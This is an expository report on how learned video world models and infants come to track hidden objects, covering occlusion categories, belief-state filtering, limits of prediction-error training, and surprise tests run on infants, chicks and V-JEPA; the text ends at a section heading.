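# Learning object permanence and object motion from data: what learned world models can be trusted to track

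## What it means to track an object that is out of sight

Object permanence is the ability to keep representing an object, including its identity and location, while it is completely out of view. The term comes from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget thought infants had to acquire this ability, and later experiments found signs of it in babies a few months old. Researchers have been trying to reproduce it in artificial neural networks since the 1990s. Most current work uses world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, and trains them on video.

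A camera gives a learned world model only a partial record of a scene. In any street or kitchen, some objects are behind or inside others, so a predictor that uses only the latest frame will lose much that still matters. It is still unclear how far observation alone can make up for this. Nobody tells the model what kinds of object exist, and it would have to learn from the video that objects persist when hidden, how they move, and how they affect one another.

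### Four abilities in one scene

A fixed camera films a table. A red ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. A hand then lowers a cup over the ball, slides the cup to the far end of the table and lifts it to reveal the ball. An adult watching this does at least four separate things without noticing.

While the ball is in view, the viewer follows it by matching the ball at one instant with the ball at the next, which software does well. Once the ball goes behind the screen, the viewer also remembers that it exists. The psychologist James Gibson argued that people perceive a difference between going out of sight and going out of existence, and that they learn it from seeing things come back. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) made that idea the training principle of a video model.

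Tracking a hidden object requires estimating where it is as well as knowing that it still exists. When a ball keeps rolling behind a screen, the viewer has to update its position without seeing it. Often the exact position can't be known. *Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory* (Tokmakov, Jabri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks behind a street sign, where an observer can tell only that the person is somewhere behind it. The right answer in such a case is a belief state, a probability distribution over the object's possible positions given everything observed so far.

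When a red ball emerges, the viewer takes it to be the same ball that went out of sight. This is re-identification, and it looks trivial with a single ball. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a harder case in which two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. A model that relies on screen position will assign each object to the wrong box.

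A system can be good at recognising an object when it reappears but poor at locating it while it is hidden, and a single score for "object permanence" can hide this difference. A system that stores only the ball's appearance, and not its position, can still recognise it on return. Paudel and colleagues built their model in stages. An intermediate version assigned a reappearing object to the memory that had held it before in 82% of cases, but placed the object correctly in only about 30% of the frames in which it was hidden, by a fairly lenient test of overlap. They then added a component that moves the remembered position during the occlusion. Correct placement rose to 81%, while re-identification rose by only four points.

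### Visible, occluded, contained, carried

The usual terms for the ways an object can be hidden come from *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues, 2020), which labels every frame of the LA-CATER benchmark, a set of synthetic videos, by the state of one target object. The target is *visible* if any part of it shows. It is *occluded* when another object completely blocks the camera's view of it, *contained* when another object covers it and stays put, and *carried* when the covering object moves and takes it along. In the scene on the table, the ball starts out visible, the screen occludes it, the lowered cup contains it and the sliding cup carries it.

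*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a set of tests for robots, follows the psychologist Renée Baillargeon in distinguishing covering (a cup over a ball) from containment (a ball in a drawer). But the LA-CATER scheme treats the ball as contained in both cases.

Shamsian and colleagues argue that hidden objects call for two different kinds of reasoning. A pedestrian behind a bus keeps walking, so a system can keep tracking her by roughly estimating her position from her earlier path. Someone who gets into a taxi moves with it, so the system has to switch to tracking the taxi.

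That switch makes the carried case the hardest. In much of the rest, a system can assume that the object stayed where it vanished or continued its last motion. Both assumptions fail once the cup slides away, because the ball's position then depends on the cup's motion. The system has to register that the ball is inside this particular cup, remember that, and apply the cup's displacement to the hidden ball. The cup stays in full view, so the evidence is better than in many occlusions, but using it is difficult. In some LA-CATER videos, a large cone also comes down over a smaller one that already covers the target, and a system that switches to the wrong cone will follow it from then on.

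Paudel and colleagues ran the leave-it-in-place rule as a baseline. With a fixed camera, it scored 58 out of 100 on occluded frames, 57 on contained ones and 42 on carried ones. The contained score is presumably not higher because a cone often moves the target before coming to rest. With a moving camera, which shifts everything in the picture, the carried score fell to 14. Carried frames make up only 4.5% of the LA-CATER training frames, against 63% in which the target is visible, so a model can fail on nearly all of them and still have a respectable overall average.

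Piaget's stages progress in the same direction. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* summarises them as starting with finding an object after watching it disappear and ending with tracking it through moves that happen out of sight.

### World models and their parts

The survey *World Models* (2026) observes that the term "world model" has no agreed definition. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, it usually means a learned model of how situations follow from one another, combined with a reward predictor so that the agent can plan. Elsewhere, people apply it to video generators that do not take actions as input. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) finds that the term is used just as loosely in robotics. This report uses the term broadly, to mean a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, sometimes given an agent's actions.

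Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, offer a notation in which the problem of hidden objects is easy to state. At time t the world is in a state wₜ, which includes every object whether or not a camera can see it. The next state follows from the world's own dynamics,

wₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | wₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is an action, if there is one, and "~" means "is drawn from", since chance may play a part. The camera yields a frame

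xₜ ~ O(· | wₜ, πₜ),

which depends on the camera's configuration πₜ and shows only part of wₜ. From the frames up to time t the model computes a summary of its own, sₜ. This is the latent state, the set of numbers in which the model describes the scene internally. With the ball under the cup, wₜ contains a ball and xₜ does not. Object permanence comes down to whether sₜ still does.

Many world models divide the work between two parts. An encoder turns the visible input into latent state, and a predictor infers the latent state of whatever is missing or still to come. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls the two jobs state estimation and state transition. V-JEPA 2, a model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, shows the division plainly. Training goes as follows. A program cuts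 a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels on a side, and removes some of them. The encoder E processes the blocks that remain. The predictor P then fills in latent descriptions for the gaps, and training reduces the error

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

over the missing blocks. Here x is the clip with its gaps, y is the clip from which the blocks came, Δ marks where the gaps are, and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Training does not adjust the copy directly, which guards against a useless solution in which every clip gets the same description. The target comes out of the video itself, with no human labels, and that is what self-supervised learning means.

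A model can lose a hidden object because the encoder never registers it, or because the encoder registers it but the predictor leaves it out when filling in the region behind the screen. Xie and Alanwar (2026) therefore test the two parts separately in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, and find that on rendered scenes V-JEPA 2 loses hidden objects in the predictor.

A model can predict further ahead by using each prediction as input to the next, a process called a rollout. *Graph World Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the build-up of error over long rollouts among the main weaknesses of classical world models. Predictions about hidden objects are especially vulnerable to this error, because no frame arrives to correct the model's estimate of the ball's position until the ball reappears.

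World models differ mainly in what they predict and how they organize the latent state. Some keep a separate memory vector, called a slot, for each object. Others, such as V-JEPA 2, predict in an unstructured latent space, which doesn't separate one object from another. Video generators predict frames, or compressed codes that decode into frames, so people can view the predictions directly.

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that divides the features of an image among K slots over a few rounds. For each location in the image, the slots' shares add up to one, so whatever goes to one slot is no longer available to the rest, and each slot tends to settle on one object. Any slot can hold an object of any class, much like the "object files" of cognitive psychology. But a slot does not guarantee permanence. Paudel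 and colleagues point out that the standard method updates every slot at full weight on every frame, so when the ball goes behind the screen, its slot fills with whatever now occupies that part of the image.

Generated video can fail in a different way, by looking right while showing events that could not happen. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, where neighbouring frames agree, from world consistency, where some possible course of events could have produced the whole clip. A clip in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out as a cube can be temporally coherent without being world-consistent.

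### How much help a model gets

Researchers often describe a model as learning without built-in knowledge of categories. Strictly, this means the model is given no class labels, such as "cup" and "ball", and no fixed list of object types. It can still form its own categories. The game-playing agent in *AXIOM* (2025) sorts objects into types by colour and shape, adds a type when the existing ones fit badly, and learns how each type moves. It then applies what it has learned about a type to new objects of that type. Its designers did, however, choose position, colour and shape as the properties to record.

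Nearly every model gets some help of this kind, and the word "self-supervised" doesn't reliably show how much. Tokmakov and colleagues use it for their training objective, which needs no labels for hidden objects. But they assume labels for visible objects, and they train on the target's true position before and after each occlusion. Those positions identify which object has come back, which is a large part of re-identification. PLATO, a 2022 model by Luis Piloto and colleagues, learned by predicting what comes next but received a true mask, or outline, of every object. In *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue that this avoided the problem, since the masks solve segmentation and tracking in advance. Their own model, Loci-Looped, takes a picture of the empty background, which they describe as its only supervised input. Paudel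 and colleagues found that the released code builds this picture from ground-truth masks, and they decline to call the model label-free.

The table sets these forms of help on a rough scale, from most to least.

| What the designers supply | Example | What it settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The target's true position, even while hidden | Shamsian and colleagues, main version | Where hidden things are |
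| Boxes and identities on visible frames | Tokmakov and colleagues | What counts as one object, and which one has returned |
| A mask for every object | PLATO | How to divide the scene and follow its parts |
| A clean background image | Traub and colleagues | Which pixels could belong to an object |
| Hand-chosen state variables | *AXIOM* | Which properties are worth recording |
| Pretrained visual features and a fixed number of slots | Paudel and colleagues | How to describe appearance, and how many objects there can be |
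| A masking scheme and a choice of videos | Assran and colleagues | Which gaps the model learns to fill, and in what footage |

The middle of the order is debatable, because a label and a design decision are different kinds of help. The same architecture can also belong at more than one level. Shamsian and colleagues trained a second version of their model with the target's position supplied only on visible frames, which they compare to a child who gets feedback only when the object reappears. Masks can also be supplied for fewer frames. *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick et al., 2023) describes a common set-up for video segmentation in which the program receives masks for the objects of interest in the first frame and must then follow those objects.

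Even systems near the bottom of the scale get some help. Paudel and colleagues use no labels at any stage, but they set the number of slots separately for each dataset (11 for LA-CATER and 15 for driving video) and start from the features of DINOv2, an image model that other researchers had already trained, also without labels. V-JEPA 2 has no slots and does not start from another model's features, but Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of video to resemble four existing datasets of human activity, and reported that the filtered footage gave better results than the raw collection.

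## Formal analysis: what prediction error teaches about hidden objects

A model trained on unlabelled video learns only from its own prediction error. Whether it can learn object permanence depends on when a model that remembers a hidden ball makes smaller errors than one that has forgotten it. Much of the answer can be derived from probability theory without training a network.

### Updating a belief about a hidden ball

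The correct way to reason about a hidden object is to revise a belief state in two steps whenever a frame arrives. Write bₜ(w) for the probability that the world is in state w at time t, given every frame so far. With a fixed camera and no actions, the first step carries the old belief forward using the world's dynamics T:

b⁻ₜ(w) = Σ T(w | w′) bₜ₋₁(w′), summed over all earlier states w′.

The second step multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would have produced the frame xₜ that the camera delivered:

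bₜ(w) ∝ O(xₜ | w) b⁻ₜ(w).

The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. Engineers have long used this method, called Bayesian filtering, for tracking. Ondrúška and Posner (2016) point out in *Deep Tracking* that the state has to contain more than a picture of the scene, because a single frame gives a ball's position but not its speed.

Suppose a ball, treated as a point, rolls at exactly 20 cm/s behind a screen 40 cm wide. It stays out of sight for two seconds. The first step is then enough to place it 20 cm past the near edge after one second and at the far edge after two.

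Measurements are rarely that exact. Say the frames before the ball vanished narrow its speed only to between 15 and 25 cm/s, with every value equally likely, and that one ball in ten stops somewhere behind the screen. If no ball comes out, the belief develops like this:

| Time since the ball vanished | Where it can be if it is still rolling | Probability that it stops behind the screen |
|---|---|---|
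| 1.0 s | 15 to 25 cm from the near edge | 10% |
| 1.6 s | 24 to 40 cm | 10% |
| 2.0 s | 30 to 40 cm | 18% |
| 2.5 s | 37.5 to 40 cm | 53% |
| 2.7 s | nowhere | 100% |

For the first 1.6 seconds, every possible state produces the same bare frame, so the second step changes nothing and the belief only spreads out. After that, the fastest ball would have emerged. Each further frame without a ball rules out the speeds that would have brought it into view, and their probability shifts to slower speeds and to the possibility that the ball has stopped. By 2.7 seconds the ball must have stopped, although the picture hasn't changed since it vanished.

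At two seconds, a model that ignored these empty frames would place half of its probability for a rolling ball on positions beyond the screen, in open view, where no ball is visible. A model that used the frames but gave the ball no chance of stopping would have no possible state left at 2.7 seconds.

### The error comes when the ball does

A learned model starts without T or O. Ondrúška and Posner replace both steps with one learned function. It takes the previous belief and the new frame and returns a new belief, stored as a vector. Training adjusts the function to reduce the model's prediction error.

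At ten frames per second, the ball moving at 20 cm/s is missing from about 20 frames. The correct prediction for each of those frames is the same bare screen, wherever the ball is. So a model that places the ball at 5 cm, one that places it at 35 cm and one that no longer represents it can all have the same error. Their errors differ only when the ball comes out. Shamsian and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained with position labels on visible frames only, and needed an extra loss to constrain the model on hidden frames.

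The correction at reappearance has to reach back to the moment when the ball was last in view. In a recurrent network, which updates its latent state s frame by frame, it passes through a product of derivatives,

∂L/∂s₀ = ∂L/∂s₂₀ · ∂s₂₀/∂s₁₉ · … · ∂s₁/∂s₀,

where L is the error at reappearance and s₀ the state just before the ball vanished. If each of the twenty state-to-state factors shrinks the signal by a tenth, 12% of it gets through. If each shrinks it by 30%, less than a thousandth does. A transformer, which can look at all the frames in its window at once, avoids this chain, but it still needs both ends of the gap in the window.

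Some evidence suggests that training on next-step prediction is enough to make a network keep information it has no immediate use for. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbol sequences from artificial processes whose correct belief states they could calculate. One process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same forecast for the next symbol, much as a screen looks the same in the next frame whether or not a ball is behind it. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in the next-symbol forecast much less well (R² = 0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the theoretical reason, which is that a transformer has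 to represent the probabilities of the entire future to reach the lowest possible next-symbol loss.

But that result concerns the lowest possible loss, and a model can come close to it while remembering very little. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares an ideal predictor with the best one that uses only the last ℓ observations. It proves that the short-memory predictor is worse by at most I/ℓ on average, where I is the amount of information that the past carries about the future. For a process with 1,024 hidden states, I is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 observations limits the average shortfall to 0.1 bits. The shortfall stays small because every bad prediction is followed by an informative observation, which the short window then contains.

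The same applies to a ball that is hidden once in a one-minute clip of 600 frames. A model that doesn't retain information about the hidden ball has higher error only in the frame or two when the ball emerges, because after that the ball is visible again. Sharan and colleagues treat their theorem as partly a negative result, since it implies that average error is a poor measure of long-term memory, and they suggest scoring models at selected moments instead. For object permanence, the obvious moments are when hidden objects reappear.

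### An early network that learned from reappearances

Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, showed that a very small recurrent network could learn object permanence from prediction error. They wanted to explain why infants look longer at impossible events involving hidden objects from about 3.5 months but do not retrieve hidden objects until about eight months. They proposed that representations of hidden objects vary in strength, and that reaching for an object may require a stronger representation than showing surprise does.

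The network's visual field had seven locations at two depths, coded by 14 input units. In some sequences, a barrier slid across the near row, stopped in front of a ball in the far row for a varying time and slid back, hiding the ball for three to seven time steps. Other sequences showed only the barrier, only the ball or nothing. At each step, the network predicted the next input from the current input and its own previous state, held in 15 internal units. Its connections were then adjusted to reduce the prediction error. When the barrier withdrew, a ball appeared only if one had been there before, so retaining information about the ball reduced the error.

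To measure permanence, Munakata and colleagues took the network's prediction for the ball at the moment it was due back and subtracted its prediction at the same moment in a matched sequence that had never contained a ball. This difference grew gradually over 1,000 rounds of training, and at any stage it was smaller the longer the ball had been hidden. The network's internal pattern for the hidden ball also came to resemble its pattern for the visible ball, but faded with each step the ball stayed hidden. All 20 runs, from different random starting points, followed the same general course.

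A second version used 35 objects, each coded as a combination of three of seven features. The network never saw five of these objects in training, yet it predicted their return almost as well as that of familiar objects. Munakata and colleagues attribute this to the features that the new and familiar objects shared.

They also gave the single-ball network a second output to represent reaching, which began learning later and at a tenth of the speed. For part of training, this output responded to visible balls but hardly at all to hidden ones, while the original output already predicted the hidden ball's return. A single representation that gradually strengthens could therefore produce the pattern seen in infants. Munakata and colleagues acknowledge that the two behaviours might instead depend on separate representations.

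The task was much easier than real video. The ball never moved, so the network did not have to update a hidden position, and the input arrived already divided into barrier and ball. Every hidden ball reappeared, and the barrier always approached from the same side. Munakata and colleagues acknowledged that the network would not handle a barrier approaching from the other side. They expected broader experience and a more structured network to solve this, but they did not test it.

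### Short windows, missing returns and masks

Suppose a ball disappears behind a screen and returns 20 frames later, but a designer cuts the training video into 16-frame clips. No clip contains both events. Some clips end with the ball behind the screen, and others start with only the screen visible before a ball emerges with no earlier sign of it. These clips can teach a model at most how often balls come out from behind screens. To learn about this gap, the model needs at least 23 frames: two before the gap to fix the speed, the 20 hidden frames and one after. Paudel and colleagues doubled their window from four frames to eight so that it would fit both a gap and the return. A model trained on shorter gaps might still handle longer ones, but it would be extrapolating.

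A latent state can carry information forward over more steps than the correction travels back. The 1997 network adjusted its connections after every step without sending the correction back through earlier states, and it still bridged gaps of seven steps. Its state carried over from each step to the next, from before the ball vanished until after it returned. Presumably some trace of the ball remained when it returned, and each return strengthened the connections that preserved that trace.

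Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, also separated the two distances. In a shell game, a ball lies under one of several identical cups that are swapped around. Their model carried its state through the whole game, while corrections ran back through only eight groups of frames. After training on games of up to 30 swaps, it answered 99% of 50-swap games correctly. But during training it received the ball's true position after every group, so the correction never had to cross a gap. This does not show that corrections reaching back only eight groups would be enough for a model that learns only from reappearances.

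What a model learns about hidden objects also depends on how often they reappear in the training data. When a screen lifts and there is no ball behind it, a model that predicted one has a larger error than a model that did not keep track of it. V-JEPA 2 trains on absolute error, so its best single guess between two outcomes is the more common one. If fewer than half of hidden objects reappear when they are due, and nothing in the scene indicates which ones will, the best guess is always an empty background, and the model learns to treat hidden objects as gone.

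If a clip ends with the screen still in place, remembering the ball neither helps nor hurts the model's predictions for that clip. But remembering it takes up capacity that could reduce errors elsewhere, so training may favour forgetting. Ordinary footage contains many objects that never return, because people walk out of shot and editors cut away.

Designers can get a stronger training signal by hiding parts of the input themselves. Ondrúška and Posner explain that a network scored only on what it can currently see would learn to copy its input. They therefore blanked the whole input for several steps and scored the network on what the sensor had recorded during that time. To do well, the network had to move each object along its path without seeing it. On simulated laser scans of circles moving at constant speed, this worked almost as well as training on the complete scene. The network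 also filled in objects where the sensor had no view, although the training never scored those places. Ondrúška and Posner suspect this happened because a complete scene is easier to model than one with holes in it.

Masking only part of each frame, as V-JEPA 2's training does, gives a weaker signal. If a mask covers 100 patches of a wooden table and one of them contains a ball, a model that fills the whole area with wood copied from the visible surroundings gets 99 patches right with no memory. Xie and Alanwar suggest this may be why V-JEPA 2's predictor loses hidden objects. Their experiments support the explanation but do not isolate it as the cause.

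### What more video cannot settle

Some facts about hidden objects make no difference to any later frame, and prediction error can't reveal them. *Computational Mechanics*, a theoretical paper on the limits of prediction, groups two histories h and h′ into the same "causal state" when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) spells out the consequence, which is that no new observation can help to tell which of the two histories occurred. A predictor gains nothing by keeping them apart.

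Two identical red balls roll behind a screen from opposite ends at the same speed, and later one comes out at each end. They may have passed each other, or they may have met head-on and bounced back. If the balls have equal mass and lose no energy in the collision, there is a ball in the same places at the same times in both cases. The videos are then identical, and no amount of such footage will show whether the balls swapped places unless a visible difference, such as a scratch on one ball, distinguishes them.

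In open view, motion can distinguish the balls just as the scratch can. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) gives a condition under which identical objects stay distinguishable, 2d < Δ, where d is the farthest any object moves between frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. At ten frames per second, balls rolling at 20 cm/s move 2 cm per frame, so they need to stay more than 4 cm apart. Behind the screen, each ball travels 40 cm between sightings, so the condition would require them to stay more than 80 cm apart, which is impossible while both are behind a 40 cm screen.

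A ball that never returns raises a similar problem. If nobody moves the screen, the frames are the same whether the ball is still behind it or has fallen through a hole in the table. A model can learn from other clips how often lifting a screen reveals a ball, and apply that rate here. This may be a sensible guess, but the video provides no way to check it. Prediction error supports only the claim that objects tend to come back under certain conditions, which is narrower than Piaget's concept that objects exist whether or not anyone perceives them.

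In the shell game, by contrast, the data do contain the answer, because someone eventually lifts a cup. The difficulty is computational, since each swap has to be applied to the result of the one before. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is NC¹-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can directly solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that most theorists believe is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no such network can answer correctly for games of every length, however much video it has trained on, unless it writes down intermediate results or carries a state through time.

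Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in games with three cups, which the proof does not cover. In a model without recurrence, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after roughly ten swaps there were no layers left. On 50-swap games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 35%, about the level of guessing, when it had to answer at once, and 97% when it could reason in text first.

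None of these arguments determines what a particular trained network does. Only experiments on that network can show what it retains about hidden objects. The arguments concern either the best possible predictor, which training rarely reaches, or the direction in which errors push a model. A network with an excellent average error may retain no information about hidden objects, or it may, like the one Ondrúška and Posner trained, represent things that were never scored in training. When Xie and Alanwar continued training V-JEPA 2 with different masks and videos, how long it retained a hidden object changed, although the architecture was the same.

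## Surprise tests: possible and impossible events shown to infants and models

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at two matched events, one of which breaks a physical rule. Looking longer at the impossible event suggests that the infant expected the rule to hold. Researchers now use this method, called violation of expectation, on learned models too, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. Several objections to the infant experiments also apply to the model experiments.

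### The rotating screen

Piaget put the beginning of object permanence at about nine months. Before that age, infants who watch someone cover a toy with a cloth do not lift the cloth to get it, although they can both lift a cloth and grasp a toy. Piaget concluded that for a younger infant, an object stops existing once it is out of sight. But infants younger than about nine months also cannot yet use one action to make another possible, such as lifting a cloth to reach a toy. They might therefore know the toy is there but be unable to organise the search.

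In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) devised a test that required no reaching. Twenty-one infants, on average just under five and a half months old, sat facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a stage like a drawbridge. They first watched it swing away from them through 180 degrees and back, with nothing behind it, until they looked for only about half as long as at the start. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped where it met the box at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, and when it returned the box was still there. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror, which let them switch the infant's view to an identical stage with no box.

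An infant who has forgotten the box should look longer at the shorter swing, because it is new, whereas the impossible event repeats the familiar swing. An infant who remembers the box and expects solid things not to pass through each other should look longer at the impossible event, even though its motion is familiar. The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side of the screen, so neither swing was impossible, and the infants showed no overall preference.

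*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the test with younger infants and with controls that had no box. The average looking times were as follows.

| Group | Full 180° swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3½ months, box, quick to lose interest beforehand | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
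| 3½ months, box, slow to lose interest beforehand | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |

The youngest group as a whole showed no reliable effect. Baillargeon divided it into quick and slow infants after seeing the data. That is normally a reason for doubt, but the same split appeared in a new experiment with 24 infants and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box.

To react in this test, an infant has to know that the box is still there and that the screen can't pass through it. A reaction is therefore evidence of both, while an infant who doesn't react might lack either one.

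### Novelty, familiarity and surprise

The main objection is that infants may look longer for reasons unrelated to whether an event is possible. They often prefer new events, but they may prefer a familiar one if they haven't finished taking it in. In the rotating-screen test, the impossible event is also the one with the familiar motion, so a preference for familiar motion would also make infants look at it longer.

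Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, expressed this as a simple additive model. For infants who have first watched the bare screen swing through 180 degrees, it gives

looking time (180°, with box) = L − R + B + P

looking time (120°, with box) = L + R + B − P

where L is the general level of looking, R is the effect of a change in the screen's rotation, B is the effect of a change in whether a box is present, and P is the effect of impossibility. R is positive if infants prefer a new rotation and negative if they prefer the familiar one. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2P − 2R. The difference that Baillargeon and her colleagues found could therefore come from a positive P or from a negative R.

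Changing what the infants watch first separates P from R. If they first watch the screen stop at the box, the full swing becomes the new rotation, and the difference becomes 2P + 2R. Adding this to the earlier difference cancels R and leaves only P. Bogartz and colleagues tested 36 infants of about five and a half months in three groups, each with a different opening event. They found that novelty and familiarity, not impossibility, accounted for the looking times. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had watched the opening event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation than those who had watched it seven times. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the 1985 result is not evidence of object permanence.

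Their model also predicts that, if P is zero, infants in Baillargeon's experiment and its controls should prefer the full swing by the same amount, −2R, with or without a box. At four and a half months, the difference was 11.5 seconds with a box and −1.1 seconds without one. A preference for the familiar rotation could explain both figures only if the box itself caused that preference, perhaps because a new object gave the infants more to take in. The 1985 control, in which a new box stood beside the screen, also counts against this explanation, but the evidence is mixed because infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials.

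A 2005 sandbox experiment, described in the review *The violation of expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), gives another reason to doubt that novelty alone explains how long infants look. Some five-month-olds repeatedly watched an object go into the sand and come out at the same place. They later looked longer when it came out somewhere else. Others repeatedly watched it go in at one place and come out at another, which is impossible. When it then came out where it had gone in, these infants looked no longer than at the familiar impossible event. If infants were responding only to novelty, both groups should have looked longer at the change. Margoni and colleagues suggest that the second group could make no sense of what they had seen and so formed no expectation, though a null result in infants can have many causes.

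Other measures support the idea that infants are reacting to a violation. In work that Margoni and colleagues review, seven-month-olds who saw the wrong number of objects behind a lowered screen showed brain activity resembling an adult's response to an error. Eleven-month-olds who saw a toy apparently pass through an obstacle were more likely to bang it afterwards, and those who saw a toy hang in the air were more likely to drop it. They lost interest if someone showed them how the trick worked, for example by revealing a hole in the obstacle. A preference for familiar motion would not easily explain these results. But these infants were older than Baillargeon's, so the results show that a violation can hold an infant's attention, but not that it did so at four or five months.

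Some newer results count against early object permanence. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports that changes in pupil size revealed expectations about hidden objects only in the older group. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, infants looked just as long at something that was simply new as at an object that had impossibly changed its identity. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* says the cause of longer looking remains "hotly debated". Baillargeon's controls make it hard to explain longer looking purely by familiarity, but looking time alone doesn't establish what a five-month-old believes about a hidden box.

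### Chicks raised in an impossible world

Infants of three and a half months may have object permanence, but by then they have had over a hundred days of watching things disappear and return. Baillargeon left open whether infants are born with object permanence or with a mechanism that learns it from a few observations. Distinguishing the two would require controlling everything a subject sees from birth, which is possible only with animals.

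Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a virtual room. For the first four days the room contained a single moving object and nothing for it to go behind, so none of the chicks had seen one object hide another before the tests began. Newly hatched chicks become attached to a lone moving object and try to stay near it. In the tests, two screens rose from the floor. On some trials the object moved behind one of them. On others a screen slid over to cover the object and carried it back to the side, the case that video trackers handle worst. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved by itself, and seven did so when the screen had carried it. The preference was weak by the second minute.

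A second experiment gave chicks evidence against permanence. Four chicks lived in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, with no path between them. They saw this happen thousands of times. Four others saw the object come back out from behind the same screen. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks received no further feedback. All eight spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared.

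The unnatural world was as predictable as the natural one, so a network trained only to reduce prediction error in the unnatural world would learn to expect the object at the opposite screen. The chicks did not learn this, which means their expectations about hidden objects can't simply reflect the regularities they saw after hatching.

The chicks in the second experiment may simply have walked to where they last saw the object, which would have led them to the same screen even if they represented nothing behind it. The carried trials in the first experiment count against this explanation, because the object had vanished in the middle of the room, but the second experiment had no such trials. It also had only four chicks in each group, although each chick showed a clear preference.

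Object permanence may still involve some learning. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina as connected patches moving along continuous paths. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves, combined with a learning rule that favours temporal continuity, could train the visual system before the eyes have seen anything. They also point out that experience can impair object permanence. In earlier rearing studies, chicks developed this impairment if they watched objects jump about in plain view, but not if the jumps were hidden.

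The chick experiments study how one kind of brain gets its expectations. They can't show whether a built-in expectation is necessary, because some other system might reach the same result by learning from video. Researchers can test this possibility by training a model on video.

### How V-JEPA learns, and how researchers measure its surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the surprise test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Both models learn by filling in masked video, using an encoder E, a predictor P and a slowly updated copy of the encoder, E′, that supplies the targets. In the version of V-JEPA tested, each clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. A program cuts the clip into 1,568 small patches, then hides ten large, overlapping areas of the picture for the whole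 clip. Eight of these areas each cover about 15% of the frame, and the other two each cover about 70%.

At each training step, the weights θ′ of the copy move slightly towards the weights θ of E,

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ,

with α starting at 0.998 and rising towards 1. The copy therefore moves at most 0.2% of the way in one step.

Because the error is measured between descriptions rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. VideoMAEv2, which Garrido and colleagues chose for comparison, predicts the pixels of missing patches, so it has to account for such details.

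To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues hid the future in place of these areas. The model receives the first C frames of a short window and predicts descriptions of the next M. Its surprise at time t is

S_t = ‖P(E(frames t to t+C)) − E′(frames t to t+C+M)‖₁,

with only the M future frames counted in the comparison. The window then moves forward two frames and the calculation repeats. Averaging S_t over the video gives one score. In a pair of videos, the model counts as correct if the impossible one has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Earlier researchers had scored models in much the same way, including PLATO, which received object masks.

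On IntPhys, the best-known of these benchmarks, a window held 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, or about 2.1 seconds. If a ball stays hidden for longer than that, V-JEPA can't use its disappearance to predict its return. Garrido and colleagues also tried several values of C at each starting point and kept the lowest error. This removes the spike in error when a new object enters the picture, an event that is possible but hard to predict.

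### V-JEPA on the original IntPhys

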